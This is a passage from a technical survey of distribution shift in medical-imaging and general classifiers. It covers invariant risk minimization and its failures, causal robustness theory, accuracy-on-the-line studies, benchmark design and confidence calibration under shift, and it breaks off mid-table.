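The best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91 in the environment where σ² is 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the one where it is 20. Ordinary training relies mostly on X₂, the effect of Y, because it is a nearly exact copy of Y. When X₁ is the only input, its best weight is 1 in both environments. If somebody sets X₂ to a million, the rule that uses only X₁ predicts Y as well as before, but the rules that also use X₂ fail badly.

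IRM looks for a representation of the input on which one classifier is best everywhere:

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for every e

Here e is a training environment, and Rᵉ is the expected loss in it. Φ turns the input into a representation, w turns the representation into a prediction, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w. The condition on w ensures that no environment could lower its loss by using a different classifier on the same representation. If Φ kept a scanner mark that was more informative at one hospital than at another, each hospital would generally need a different w.

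Checking the condition exactly means solving a separate minimisation problem for each environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. In this practical version, IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies it:

minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1

The gradient ∇_w measures how quickly the loss changes when all predictions are scaled up or down. It is zero if no small rescaling would reduce the loss. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

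Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on coloured images of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for digits up to four and 1 for the rest, but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so no rule based on shape could be right more than 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over ten runs.

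| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRMv1 performed nearly as well as the network trained without colour, even though its training data did not identify colour as the unreliable feature. It did require each training image to be labelled with the environment it came from.

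### How the method can fail

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance carries over to unseen environments, but their proof covers only linear representations. They left the nonlinear case, which includes deep networks, for future work. The proof also requires many environments, about d − r + d/r for d input features and a representation of rank r (roughly, r independent combinations of the features). For 100 features and a rank of 10, that is 100 environments.

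With too few environments, an unreliable combination of features can appear stable. For example, suppose two marks, A and B, each have independent noise of variance 1. At one hospital, A averages 2 in sick patients and −2 in healthy ones, while B averages 1 and −1. At another hospital, these averages are swapped. The sum A + B averages 3 in sick patients and −3 in healthy ones at both hospitals, so among classifiers that use only this sum, the same one is best at both, which satisfies IRM's condition. At a third hospital, both marks might be unrelated to whether a patient is sick.

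*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves for a linear model that IRM can fail in this way when there are at least as many unstable features as training environments. For nonlinear models, it shows that a predictor can very nearly satisfy the condition in training and still behave like an ordinary one on data that differ enough from the training data.

IRMv1 has a further weakness, because its penalty is less strict than the original condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) demonstrates that this can matter even with two simple features. Take the lesion and the mark from the earlier example, with the same +1 and −1 coding and the same independence, and let the prediction be v₁ times the lesion plus v₂ times the mark. The lesion now agrees with the label 90% of the time at every hospital, a correlation of a = 0.8. The mark agrees 80% of the time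 at one training hospital and 75% at the other, so its correlation b is 0.6 at the first and 0.5 at the second. With squared error as the loss, the penalty is zero when:

v₁² + v₂² + 2ab v₁v₂ = a v₁ + b v₂

One solution uses the lesion alone, with v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = 0. Another, with v₁ = 0.625 and v₂ = 0.33, also uses the mark and satisfies the equation for any value of b. The second solution has an average loss of 0.32 at the training hospitals, compared with 0.36 for the first, so IRMv1 with a strong penalty selects the second.

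At a hospital where the mark agrees with the label only 10% of the time, the selected rule's loss rises to 0.76. A rule from ordinary training on the same two hospitals would have a loss of 0.61, and a rule using the lesion alone still has a loss of 0.36. The yes-or-no decisions would not change in this small example, because the lesion has the larger weight, but the predicted values would be much less accurate. The penalty checks only whether rescaling every prediction by the same factor would help, not whether a given prediction means the same thing at each hospital.

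### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt, both at Google DeepMind, proved that, under certain assumptions, no system can cope with every change without causal knowledge. They consider an agent, such as a doctor judging a patient's risk from symptoms, that observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a utility. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision rule.

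The theorem concerns an agent that has zero regret after every local intervention and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. Such an agent's decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. If the regret is small but not zero, the reconstruction has an error that grows in proportion to the regret, and it may miss weak causal links.

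Richens and Everitt prove this by giving the agent mixtures of interventions and varying the proportions until the agent's best decision changes. The proportions at which it changes depend on the environment's probabilities, so enough of these proportions determine the whole model. They also show that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with small regret, provided the agent knows which intervention has taken place.

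The theorem assumes that the decision does not alter the variables that determine the utility. This fits diagnosis, since naming a disease does not change it, but not treatment. The theorem also assumes that the best decision rule depends on the distribution, and it excludes a negligible set of environments in which effects cancel exactly. Its most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interventions on all the relevant variables, including hidden ones. Changes in how people selected the data are not naturally interventions of this kind.

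A fixed image classifier does not generally meet these conditions, because it applies one rule to every image, while the theorem assumes that different shifts can call for different rules. A high score at one hospital therefore provides no evidence that the classifier contains a causal model. A failure at another hospital also does not prove that the lack of a causal model caused it. The theorem implies that an agent without an approximate causal model will do badly under some shift in the large set, but not that it will do badly under any given one. Even with a perfect causal model, a network would still have to obtain or infer how common edema is at a new hospital.

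The theorem does limit what a system can learn from one hospital's data. In the shadow example, no number of labelled images from the first hospital would show whether the disease caused the shadow or the shadow prompted the label. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside adaptation. Unlabelled images from elsewhere can help if one knows which variable changed. For example, if an intervention on the disease changes how often the shadow appears, the disease influences the shadow.

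### Do causal features work better in new places?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 prediction tasks that used tables of data rather than images. The tasks covered health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and each had data from several groups or places. For each task, they used published research and expert advice to select the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. They also selected a broader set of features that arguably do.

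For diabetes, the strict selection contained 4 of 25 features, including education and past smoking. The broader selection added features such as obesity, which can lead to diabetes but can also result from its treatment. Neither selection included high blood pressure or heart disease, both of which diabetes makes more likely.

In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both on the original population and on the new one. They also lost no more accuracy when applied to the new population. Adding features that are effects of the outcome to the causal ones improved accuracy on the new population. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) typically performed no better than standard models trained on the causal features.

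One reason is that the restriction discards much of the information. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, the strict selection kept 5 of 7,491 features. The theory guarantees only that a model using all the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error when the other features may change by any amount. After a mild change, a model that uses every feature can still predict better. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory, but argue that data like theirs are unlikely to meet its assumptions, and that supporters of causal methods now have to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed.

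In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues replied that the test had not compared stable features with unstable ones. In the three tasks with the largest gaps, they found that many features on the causal lists, such as race and place of birth in the income task, had relationships with the outcome that changed considerably between populations. Many features outside the lists had stable relationships with the outcome. This suggests that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features, or that unmeasured confounders affected the relationships.

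Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial case in which a model using only the causal feature did better once the influence of the other features reversed. However, their formula for the outcome includes those other features, so the experiment supports using stable features more directly than using causal ones. The reply explains the original result but does not overturn it. If experts cannot reliably identify stable causal features among named columns such as age and education, it will be even harder to find them among the pixels of a scan.

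When a diagnostic model's label is a biopsy result, the image is an effect of the disease, so a model limited to causes could not use it. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) uses skin cancer as an example. A model based only on the causes of the disease is stable across populations but does not use the symptoms. Adding a symptom that looks the same in every population can make the model more accurate without making it less stable, but a symptom that varies with skin tone can cause errors in a new population.

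If nobody knows whether a symptom is stable, a few labelled cases from the new population can help choose between the candidate models. Kostin and colleagues proved that this works for linear regression if there is plenty of original data, the change in the inputs is limited, and the candidates' errors on the new population differ by more than roughly log(k)/n, where k is the number of candidates and n is the number of labelled cases. No method can choose reliably when the difference is smaller. Large shifts in the underlying mechanisms tend to produce large differences in error, so causal knowledge is most valuable when the new population is very unlike the old one.

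### Dividing a loss between scanner and annotator

Causal graphs are also useful for finding out which change caused a failure. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) used them this way in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, which studied networks that outline the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis. They had scans of 53 patients from four centres, with outlines by seven annotators, and measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by two outlines divided by the sum of their areas.

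To estimate how a network would perform if only the scanners or only the annotators changed, the researchers gave more weight to training cases that resembled the new data in that respect. They calculated the weights using classifiers trained to tell the old data from the new. The effect of each change can depend on which comes first, so they averaged it over both orders, a method known as Shapley values. Suppose a new scanner alone would lower performance by 4 points, a new annotator alone by 6, and both together by 14. The scanner accounts for 4 points if it changes first and 8 if it changes second, so its share is the average, 6. The annotator's share is the remaining 8.

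In one experiment, the researchers trained networks on one annotator's outlines and tested them against the other annotators' outlines. In the other, they trained networks on data from three centres and tested them on data from the fourth. The table gives the average loss in Dice score attributed to each change, with the spread after the ± sign.

| Experiment | Change of scanner | Change of annotator |
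|---|---|---|
| New annotator | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 7.4% ± 8.9% |
| New centre | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 2.6% ± 5.8% |

On average, the method attributed most of the loss to whatever the researchers had deliberately changed, so it passed a basic check. But the spreads are larger than the averages, and the experiments used only one dataset. Gordaliza and colleagues acknowledge that the true shares are unknown and that the method depends on having the right causal graph. They suggest that the smaller share in each experiment reflects confounding, for example because different annotators may have labelled different kinds of cases.

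Both kinds of loss can occur without a shortcut. A network that relied only on lesions would still do worse if a new scanner changed how lesions appeared. It would also score lower against an annotator who drew wider outlines, even if its outlines were as good as before.

### When missing data or poor images are enough

Under covariate shift, a network can fail because its training data had too few images of some kind. A network trained only on adults might misread a child's chest image without relying on any confounder. Adding more varied images to the training data can help. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* notes that reusing a network trained on other data is often effective when only the inputs change.

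Knowledge of a disease cannot make up for information missing from the image. If 30 of every 100 lesions leave no trace on a low-resolution scan, a classifier that has only the scan can flag the patients with those lesions no more often than it flags healthy patients.

Causal knowledge matters most when a network relies on a correlation that a confounder or a selection rule created. Developers can use it to foresee the failure, which they cannot do by testing the network at the original hospital. None of the studies described here measures how much of the performance lost between hospitals arises in this way. Retraining on more varied data would not reveal that share, because such data can both fill gaps in the training set and weaken accidental correlations.

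The size of a fall in accuracy sometimes hints at its cause. On the coloured digits, a model trained in the ordinary way scored 17%, where guessing would have scored 50%. Missing information alone would push accuracy towards 50%, so a score far below that suggests that a correlation or the meaning of the labels has reversed. The worst chest X-ray results from Rafferty and Rajan and from Chandrashekar and colleagues were close to chance. A vanished correlation, unreadable images or unreliable labels could each cause this. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to change one thing at a time, for example by scanning the same patients on two machines and keeping the same labels.

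## How much accuracy is lost, and whether larger models lose less

The chest X-ray network from NIH missed almost every case of edema at Stanford, yet its average AUC was higher in Hanoi than at NIH. A model can therefore lose nearly all of its performance, or none, when the distribution changes. Theory can set an upper limit on the loss, and comparing many models on the same pair of test sets can show how large it usually is.

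### An upper limit on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit that applies to any yes-or-no classifier f chosen from a set of rules H. If R is the error rate, P the training distribution and Q the new one, then:

R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ

The first term on the right is the error rate that an ordinary held-out test estimates. The second term, ½ d, measures how much the two distributions differ, using pairs of rules in H. Each pair disagrees on some share of the images from P and some share of the images from Q, and ½ d is the largest gap between those shares. Estimating it requires images from both places but no labels. The third term, λ, is the smallest sum of error rates on P and Q that any single rule in H can achieve, so it is large if no rule in H works well in both places.

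To prove the limit, let h be the rule that achieves λ. Wherever f is wrong on Q, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so f's error rate on Q is at most h's error rate on Q plus their disagreement rate on Q. Their disagreement rate on Q is at most ½ d higher than their disagreement rate on P. On P they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates on P. Adding these up gives the limit.

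In the example of the lesion and the scanner mark, if H contains only the lesion rule and the mark rule, the two disagree on 23% of scans at the training hospital and on 50% at the hospital where the mark is uninformative, so ½ d is 0.27. The lesion rule is wrong 20% of the time at each hospital, so λ is 0.40. The limit for the mark rule is 0.05 + 0.27 + 0.40 = 0.72, and its true error rate there is 0.50. For the lesion rule, the limit is 0.87 and the true error rate is 0.20. Both limits are correct, but choosing the rule with the lower limit would mean choosing the worse rule. The last two terms are the same for every rule in H, so the rule with the lowest error on the training distribution always has the lowest limit.

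With real networks the formula rarely gives a useful number. Calculating λ requires labels from the new distribution, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of those would not need a classifier trained elsewhere. The distance is also too large when H is flexible. If one network in H can tell the two hospitals' images apart perfectly, and another always gives the same answer, ½ d takes its maximum value of 1, and the formula's upper limit on the error rate is above 100%. Rafferty and Rajan's network came close to telling four collections of chest X-rays apart perfectly.

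Estimating the distance from samples adds another term:

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here m is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, 1 − δ is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible H is. Ben-David and colleagues tested linear classifiers, with v = 1,601, that judged whether product reviews were positive. With 5,000 reviews from each distribution and 95% confidence, this term alone is about 9.7.

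The distance was still useful for comparisons. Ben-David and colleagues estimated it by training a classifier to tell reviews of one kind of product from reviews of another. The easier the reviews were to tell apart, the more errors a classifier trained on the first kind tended to make on the second.

### Remaking a test set

Accuracy can fall even when nobody intends to change the distribution. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. The new ImageNet set has 10,000 photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to the originals, which online workers checked under the original instructions. The new CIFAR-10 set has 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that supplied the originals.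 The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the models they tested.

| Test set and model | Original | Remade | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |

The researchers estimated that the drop in accuracy on ImageNet cancelled about five years of progress. Chance could explain only about one percentage point of it. Overfitting to the old test sets, which the field had used for almost a decade to tune models, also seems an unlikely cause. It should have made newer networks, which had more tuning behind them, gain less on the new images than on the old ones, but they gained more. Each percentage point gained on the old test set came with a gain of about 1.1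 points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

The remaining explanation for the drop is a difference between the old and new images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the networks scored almost exactly the same as on the original ImageNet test. A small change in how people select photographs therefore changed accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The new CIFAR-10 images were harder for the models but apparently not for people, who did about equally well on both sets.

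### The straight line

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together tasks with differences between training and test data that occur in real use. One task is to classify satellite images from 2016 to 2018 after training on images from 2002 to 2013, scored on the region of the world where the model performs worst. Another is to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras that supplied no training images, so the angle, lighting and background are new. A third, Camelyon17, is to detect tumours in tissue slides from one hospital after training on slides from three others.

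In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models on these and other shifts. They plotted each model's accuracy on the new distribution against its accuracy on the training distribution. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line once they rescaled both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On this scale, the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The table gives R², the share of the variation the line accounts for.

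| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to Recht and colleagues' test set | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet to Recht and colleagues' test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images to later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Animals, networks first trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Animals, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy often fell a lot on the new distribution, but the loss was still predictable. The limit from Ben-David and colleagues can't describe this pattern, because it predicts accuracy on the new distribution only when it is close to that on the training distribution.

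Miller and colleagues showed how such a line could arise in a simple case. Suppose each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points in a space with very many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction unrelated to any of the models. For linear classifiers, the accuracies then satisfy, very nearly:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on Q) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(accuracy on P)

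If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier that is 90% accurate on P is about 82% accurate on Q, a loss of about 8 points. A classifier that is 99% accurate on P is about 95% accurate on Q, a loss of about 4 points.

The same pattern partly explains the effect of model size. When Miller and colleagues varied the size of the networks, the length of training or the number of training examples from the same source, the models' accuracy changed but they stayed on the line. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which label an image by finding the most similar training images, were on it too. A larger network usually did better on the new distribution because it also did better on the old one. A small network with the same score on the old distribution would have done about as well on the new one.

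### Where the line breaks or reverses

On Camelyon17, there was no linear relationship between accuracy at the training hospitals and accuracy at the new hospital. Networks that were about 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The spread remained wide when Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs. For artificial shifts, the strength of the linear relationship depended on how the images were altered. R² was 0.44 when they added noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images independently, but 0.93 when the noise varied across the picture in the same pattern as the images.

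Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on Camelyon17, higher accuracy at the training hospitals can go with lower accuracy at a new one. They took ten trained DenseNet-121 networks and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy at the training hospitals and lowered it at the new one. They then trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty when members of a group relied on the same features. These covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the pattern clearly. Accuracy at the training hospitals and at the new one rose together up to a point, after which it kept rising at the training hospitals but fell at the new one.

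A researcher could easily miss this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues kept only the layers retrained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band with no sign of it. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets without using the penalty. Their results don't show how common such reversals are in practice, but they do undermine the usual habit of choosing a model by its score on the training distribution, since where the relation is reversed, this discards the models that would work best elsewhere.

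Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to make the correlation negative, so that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data tend to have lower accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Whether the benchmarks test for shortcuts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the straight-line relationship between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy elsewhere reflects the choice of test data, because most of the popular test sets contain no shift that makes shortcuts harmful. Many researchers had taken the line as a sign that shortcuts are seldom a serious problem, since the models that exploit harmful shortcuts best should score highest on the training distribution and worst elsewhere.

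The scanner mark shows how this can happen. In a hypothetical series of models, each follows the mark on a random share q of scans and the lesion on the rest. At the training hospital, where the mark agrees with the label 95% of the time, their accuracy is 80 + 15q per cent. At a hospital where the mark agrees 85% of the time, it is 80 + 5q per cent. Every model that uses the mark loses accuracy, but the models that use it most are still the most accurate, so plotting accuracy at the second hospital against accuracy at the first gives a rising line. At a hospital where the mark is uninformative, accuracy is 80 − 30q per cent and the line slopes down. A test can expose the shortcut only if the correlation is reversed or weak enough, a condition that *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* also derives.

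Salaudeen and colleagues proved that the line disappears when a test set meets their conditions for exposing shortcuts. They then checked widely used datasets and found that most still show the line. The datasets came from WILDS and from DomainBed, another collection of tests for models in new settings, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

Their argument doesn't make the older measurements wrong. A test on images from later years can still show how well a network will read next year's satellite images. But it doesn't show that the network is safe from a change that breaks a correlation it relies on. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, where the new inputs are of a kind absent from training, from correlation shift, where a misleading correlation changes or reverses. A model may cope with one and fail under the other.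 The lack of a line also doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, since random noise was enough to disrupt the line on CIFAR-10.

*Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports an experiment with networks that locate objects in pictures, in which researchers controlled how strongly colour predicted the type of object. Raising the setting for this link from 0.75 to 0.9 improved accuracy on trucks by 4.2%, but lowered the detection score for trucks by 21% on a test set without the link.

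### More data, and more varied data

More training examples from the same source can reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut if they help it learn the intended feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tested this on coloured digits like those used by Arjovsky and colleagues. With 500 training examples, ordinary training reached 69% accuracy on the new distribution, compared with 82% for a network that saw only grey images. With 2,000 examples, the figures were 90% and 93%, which narrowed the gap from 13 points to 3. More examples wouldn't help with the scanner mark, because it is a better predictor than the lesion at the training hospital.

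The largest gains in accuracy have come with larger and more varied training sets. In D'Amour and colleagues' tests, BiT was about twice as accurate as ResNet-50 on ObjectNet, but it was a larger network and was trained on more data, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Miller and colleagues found that the effect of training a network on another dataset first varied with the task. Networks trained on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 or satellite images were more accurate on both the old and new distributions, but stayed on the same line relating the two accuracies as networks trained from scratch. On the animal photographs, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues suggest this is because ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which would help with a camera in a new place but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

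CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from a huge collection of images and captions from the web. It can classify a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. It did much better than earlier networks on test sets designed to be unlike ImageNet. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points out that CLIP differed from those networks in its loss function, training data and use of captions, so any of these could explain the improvement.

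*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) examined these explanations and concluded that the choice of training distribution matters most. Replacing ImageNet images with images from YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, changed the networks' robustness substantially. The study ruled out the number of training images, the captions and the loss function as the main cause. It concluded that captions help mainly by making large training sets easy to assemble.

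Close matches between CLIP's training images and the test images don't fully explain how well it generalises. The web is full of sketches, for example, so CLIP may have trained on many, while a network trained only on photographs has seen none. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) tested a version of this idea by removing every training image that was more similar to the test images than ImageNet's own images were. Networks trained on the remaining images lost little accuracy and still generalised far better than networks trained on ImageNet with comparable performance.

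However, the test removed only training images that were closer to the test images than ImageNet's photographs were, so the networks may still have learned from other sketches. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) found evidence that the kinds of image in several standard tests do appear in the training data of CLIP-based models. It also found that visual similarity to the training images did not fully explain accuracy, and proposed that how well a model had learned those images matters too. Neither study shows how much of CLIP's advantage would remain on a kind of image entirely absent from its training data. Outsiders can't check which kinds are absent if the developer doesn't disclose the training images.

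### Losses hidden in an average

Salaudeen told Stanford HAI in 2025 that researchers tend to assume that ordinary training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. A high average score on new data is weak evidence for that assumption, because the average can rise while accuracy falls on most of the images. Suppose 1,000 new images are split into a group of 400 and a group of 600, and one model gets 70% of each group right. A second model gets 85% of the smaller group right but only 65% of the larger one. Its average is higher, at 73%, even though it is less accurate on 600 of the 1,000 images.

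In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a method called OODSelect to search widely used benchmarks for groups of related images on which models that do better on the training distribution do worse. Some of the groups they found made up more than half of the standard test set. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models for the search and set aside the images that models most often got wrong, since models might fail on those because they are difficult and not because of a shortcut.

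A search through many images will turn up some groups like this by chance, so the size of the groups and the resemblance among their images are better evidence than their existence. With groups that large, a rising line for a whole test set can't rule out shortcuts, even in the benchmarks where the line looked most reassuring.

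## Why models stay confident on unfamiliar inputs

A wrong answer does less harm if the model reports low confidence, because a doctor then has a reason to check it. When a model's accuracy falls at a new hospital, however, its confidence often falls much less or not at all, partly because of how networks calculate confidence.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score for each class. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, s_K into probabilities:

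p_k = e^(s_k) / Σⱼ e^(s_j)

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With two classes and scores of 5 and 1, the confidence is e⁵/(e⁵ + e¹), or 98.2%.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of −5 and −9 also give the first class a probability of 98.2%, even if such low scores mean that the picture hardly resembles either class. A network that tells cats from dogs has to divide 100% between "cat" and "dog" even when the picture shows a chair. A high probability therefore means that one known class fits much better than the others, which is possible even when none fits well.

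Networks that detect several findings in one scan usually convert each finding's score, s, to a probability separately, with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). This is the softmax for two classes, "present" and "absent", with the score for "absent" fixed at 0. Even an unreadable scan gets a probability for every finding.

### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that many common networks become almost certain of their answers on inputs far enough from the training data. The theorem covers networks whose layers are linear apart from ReLUs and similar components.

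The scores are linear functions of the input as long as no ReLU switches between passing its number on and giving zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within a region, the score for class k is v_k·x + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants.

Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The inputs αx move outwards along a straight line, which eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, the difference between the scores of classes k and j is:

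s_k − s_j = α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

This difference grows in proportion to α. With two classes and a difference of 0.5α, the confidence is 92% when α is 5 and 99.3% when α is 10. The theorem's only exceptions are a negligible set of inputs and networks in which two classes have identical constants v within a region. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number would only slow the growth. Radial basis function networks don't have this problem, because their scores depend on the distance to stored examples and the probabilities become nearly equal far from the data.

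Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested networks on valid images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, averaged 94.9% confidence on new CIFAR-10 pictures. It averaged 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise, although none of its ten answers could be right.

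They then trained the network to give equal probabilities to noise images, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and to 26.3% on house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. The training did little to lower confidence on unfamiliar images that closely resembled the training images. On pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes, average confidence stayed at 76.4%.

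### Confident errors on familiar-looking scans

A model can also be overconfident on inputs that look familiar. In the earlier example of the lesion and the scanner mark, the model adds 1.39 for the lesion and 2.94 for the mark, each with a plus or minus sign. When the signs agree, the sum has a magnitude of 4.33, which gives a confidence of 98.7%. The magnitude falls to 1.56 and the confidence to 82.6% when they disagree. The table compares the training hospital with one where the mark is uninformative.

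| | Signs agree | Signs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Reported confidence | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy at the training hospital | 98.7% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy at the new hospital | 80% | 20% |
| Share of scans at the training hospital | 77% | 23% |
| Share of scans at the new hospital | 50% | 50% |

At the training hospital, the model's average confidence exactly matches its accuracy. At the new hospital, its average confidence is about 91%, but its accuracy is 50%. When the mark and the lesion point to different diagnoses, the model follows the mark, so it is right only in the 20% of those cases where the lesion is misleading.

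Every combination of lesion and mark at the new hospital also occurred in training, so checking whether each scan looks familiar would not reveal the problem. Monitoring many scans together might reveal it, because the share with conflicting signs rises from 23% to 50%.

### Calibration under shift

A common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

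ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. For the lesion-and-mark model, the error is 0 at the training hospital and 0.41 at the new one.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides every score by a number T before the softmax. Developers choose T using held-out data, normally from the training distribution. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it, but the highest-scoring class stays the same.

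In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested this and other methods on shifted data. They distorted the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. One alternative was an ensemble, which averaged the probabilities from ten networks with different random starting weights. Another was dropout, which averaged the probabilities from many passes through one network, with a random part of it switched off each time. The table gives the median calibration error over the distorted test sets, with the upper quartile in brackets.

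| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0.127 (0.288) | 0.102 (0.164) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 (0.180) | 0.072 (0.129) |
| Dropout | 0.034 (0.174) | 0.043 (0.109) |
| Ensemble | 0.037 (0.110) | 0.032 (0.053) |

Calibration worsened with every method tested as the distortions grew stronger. Good calibration on the original test images did not usually carry over to the distorted ones. In a separate test using clicks on online adverts, the median error was larger with temperature scaling (0.113) than with no correction (0.097). Ensembles did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

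Ensembles can help because separately trained networks often give different predictions for unfamiliar images, as D'Amour and colleagues found, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers the confidence. An ensemble would not help with the scanner mark, because every network in it would learn to rely on the mark.

In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested temperature scaling across hospitals. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 to detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and pleural effusion (fluid in the same space). The training set was 191,027 chest X-rays from Stanford, and the test X-rays came from a Boston hospital. AUC fell by 0.07 to 0.13.

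The networks were not confident enough on the Stanford data, so the fitted temperatures were below 1, from 0.75 to 0.82. The table shows the results of applying those temperatures in Boston.

| Network and finding | Average confidence when wrong, before and after | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, pneumothorax | 83.3%, 86.4% | 0.022, 0.028 |
| ResNet, effusion | 72.1%, 76.4% | 0.181, 0.181 |
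| DenseNet, pneumothorax | 79.1%, 81.9% | 0.049, 0.046 |
| DenseNet, effusion | 70.2%, 74.1% | 0.100, 0.105 |

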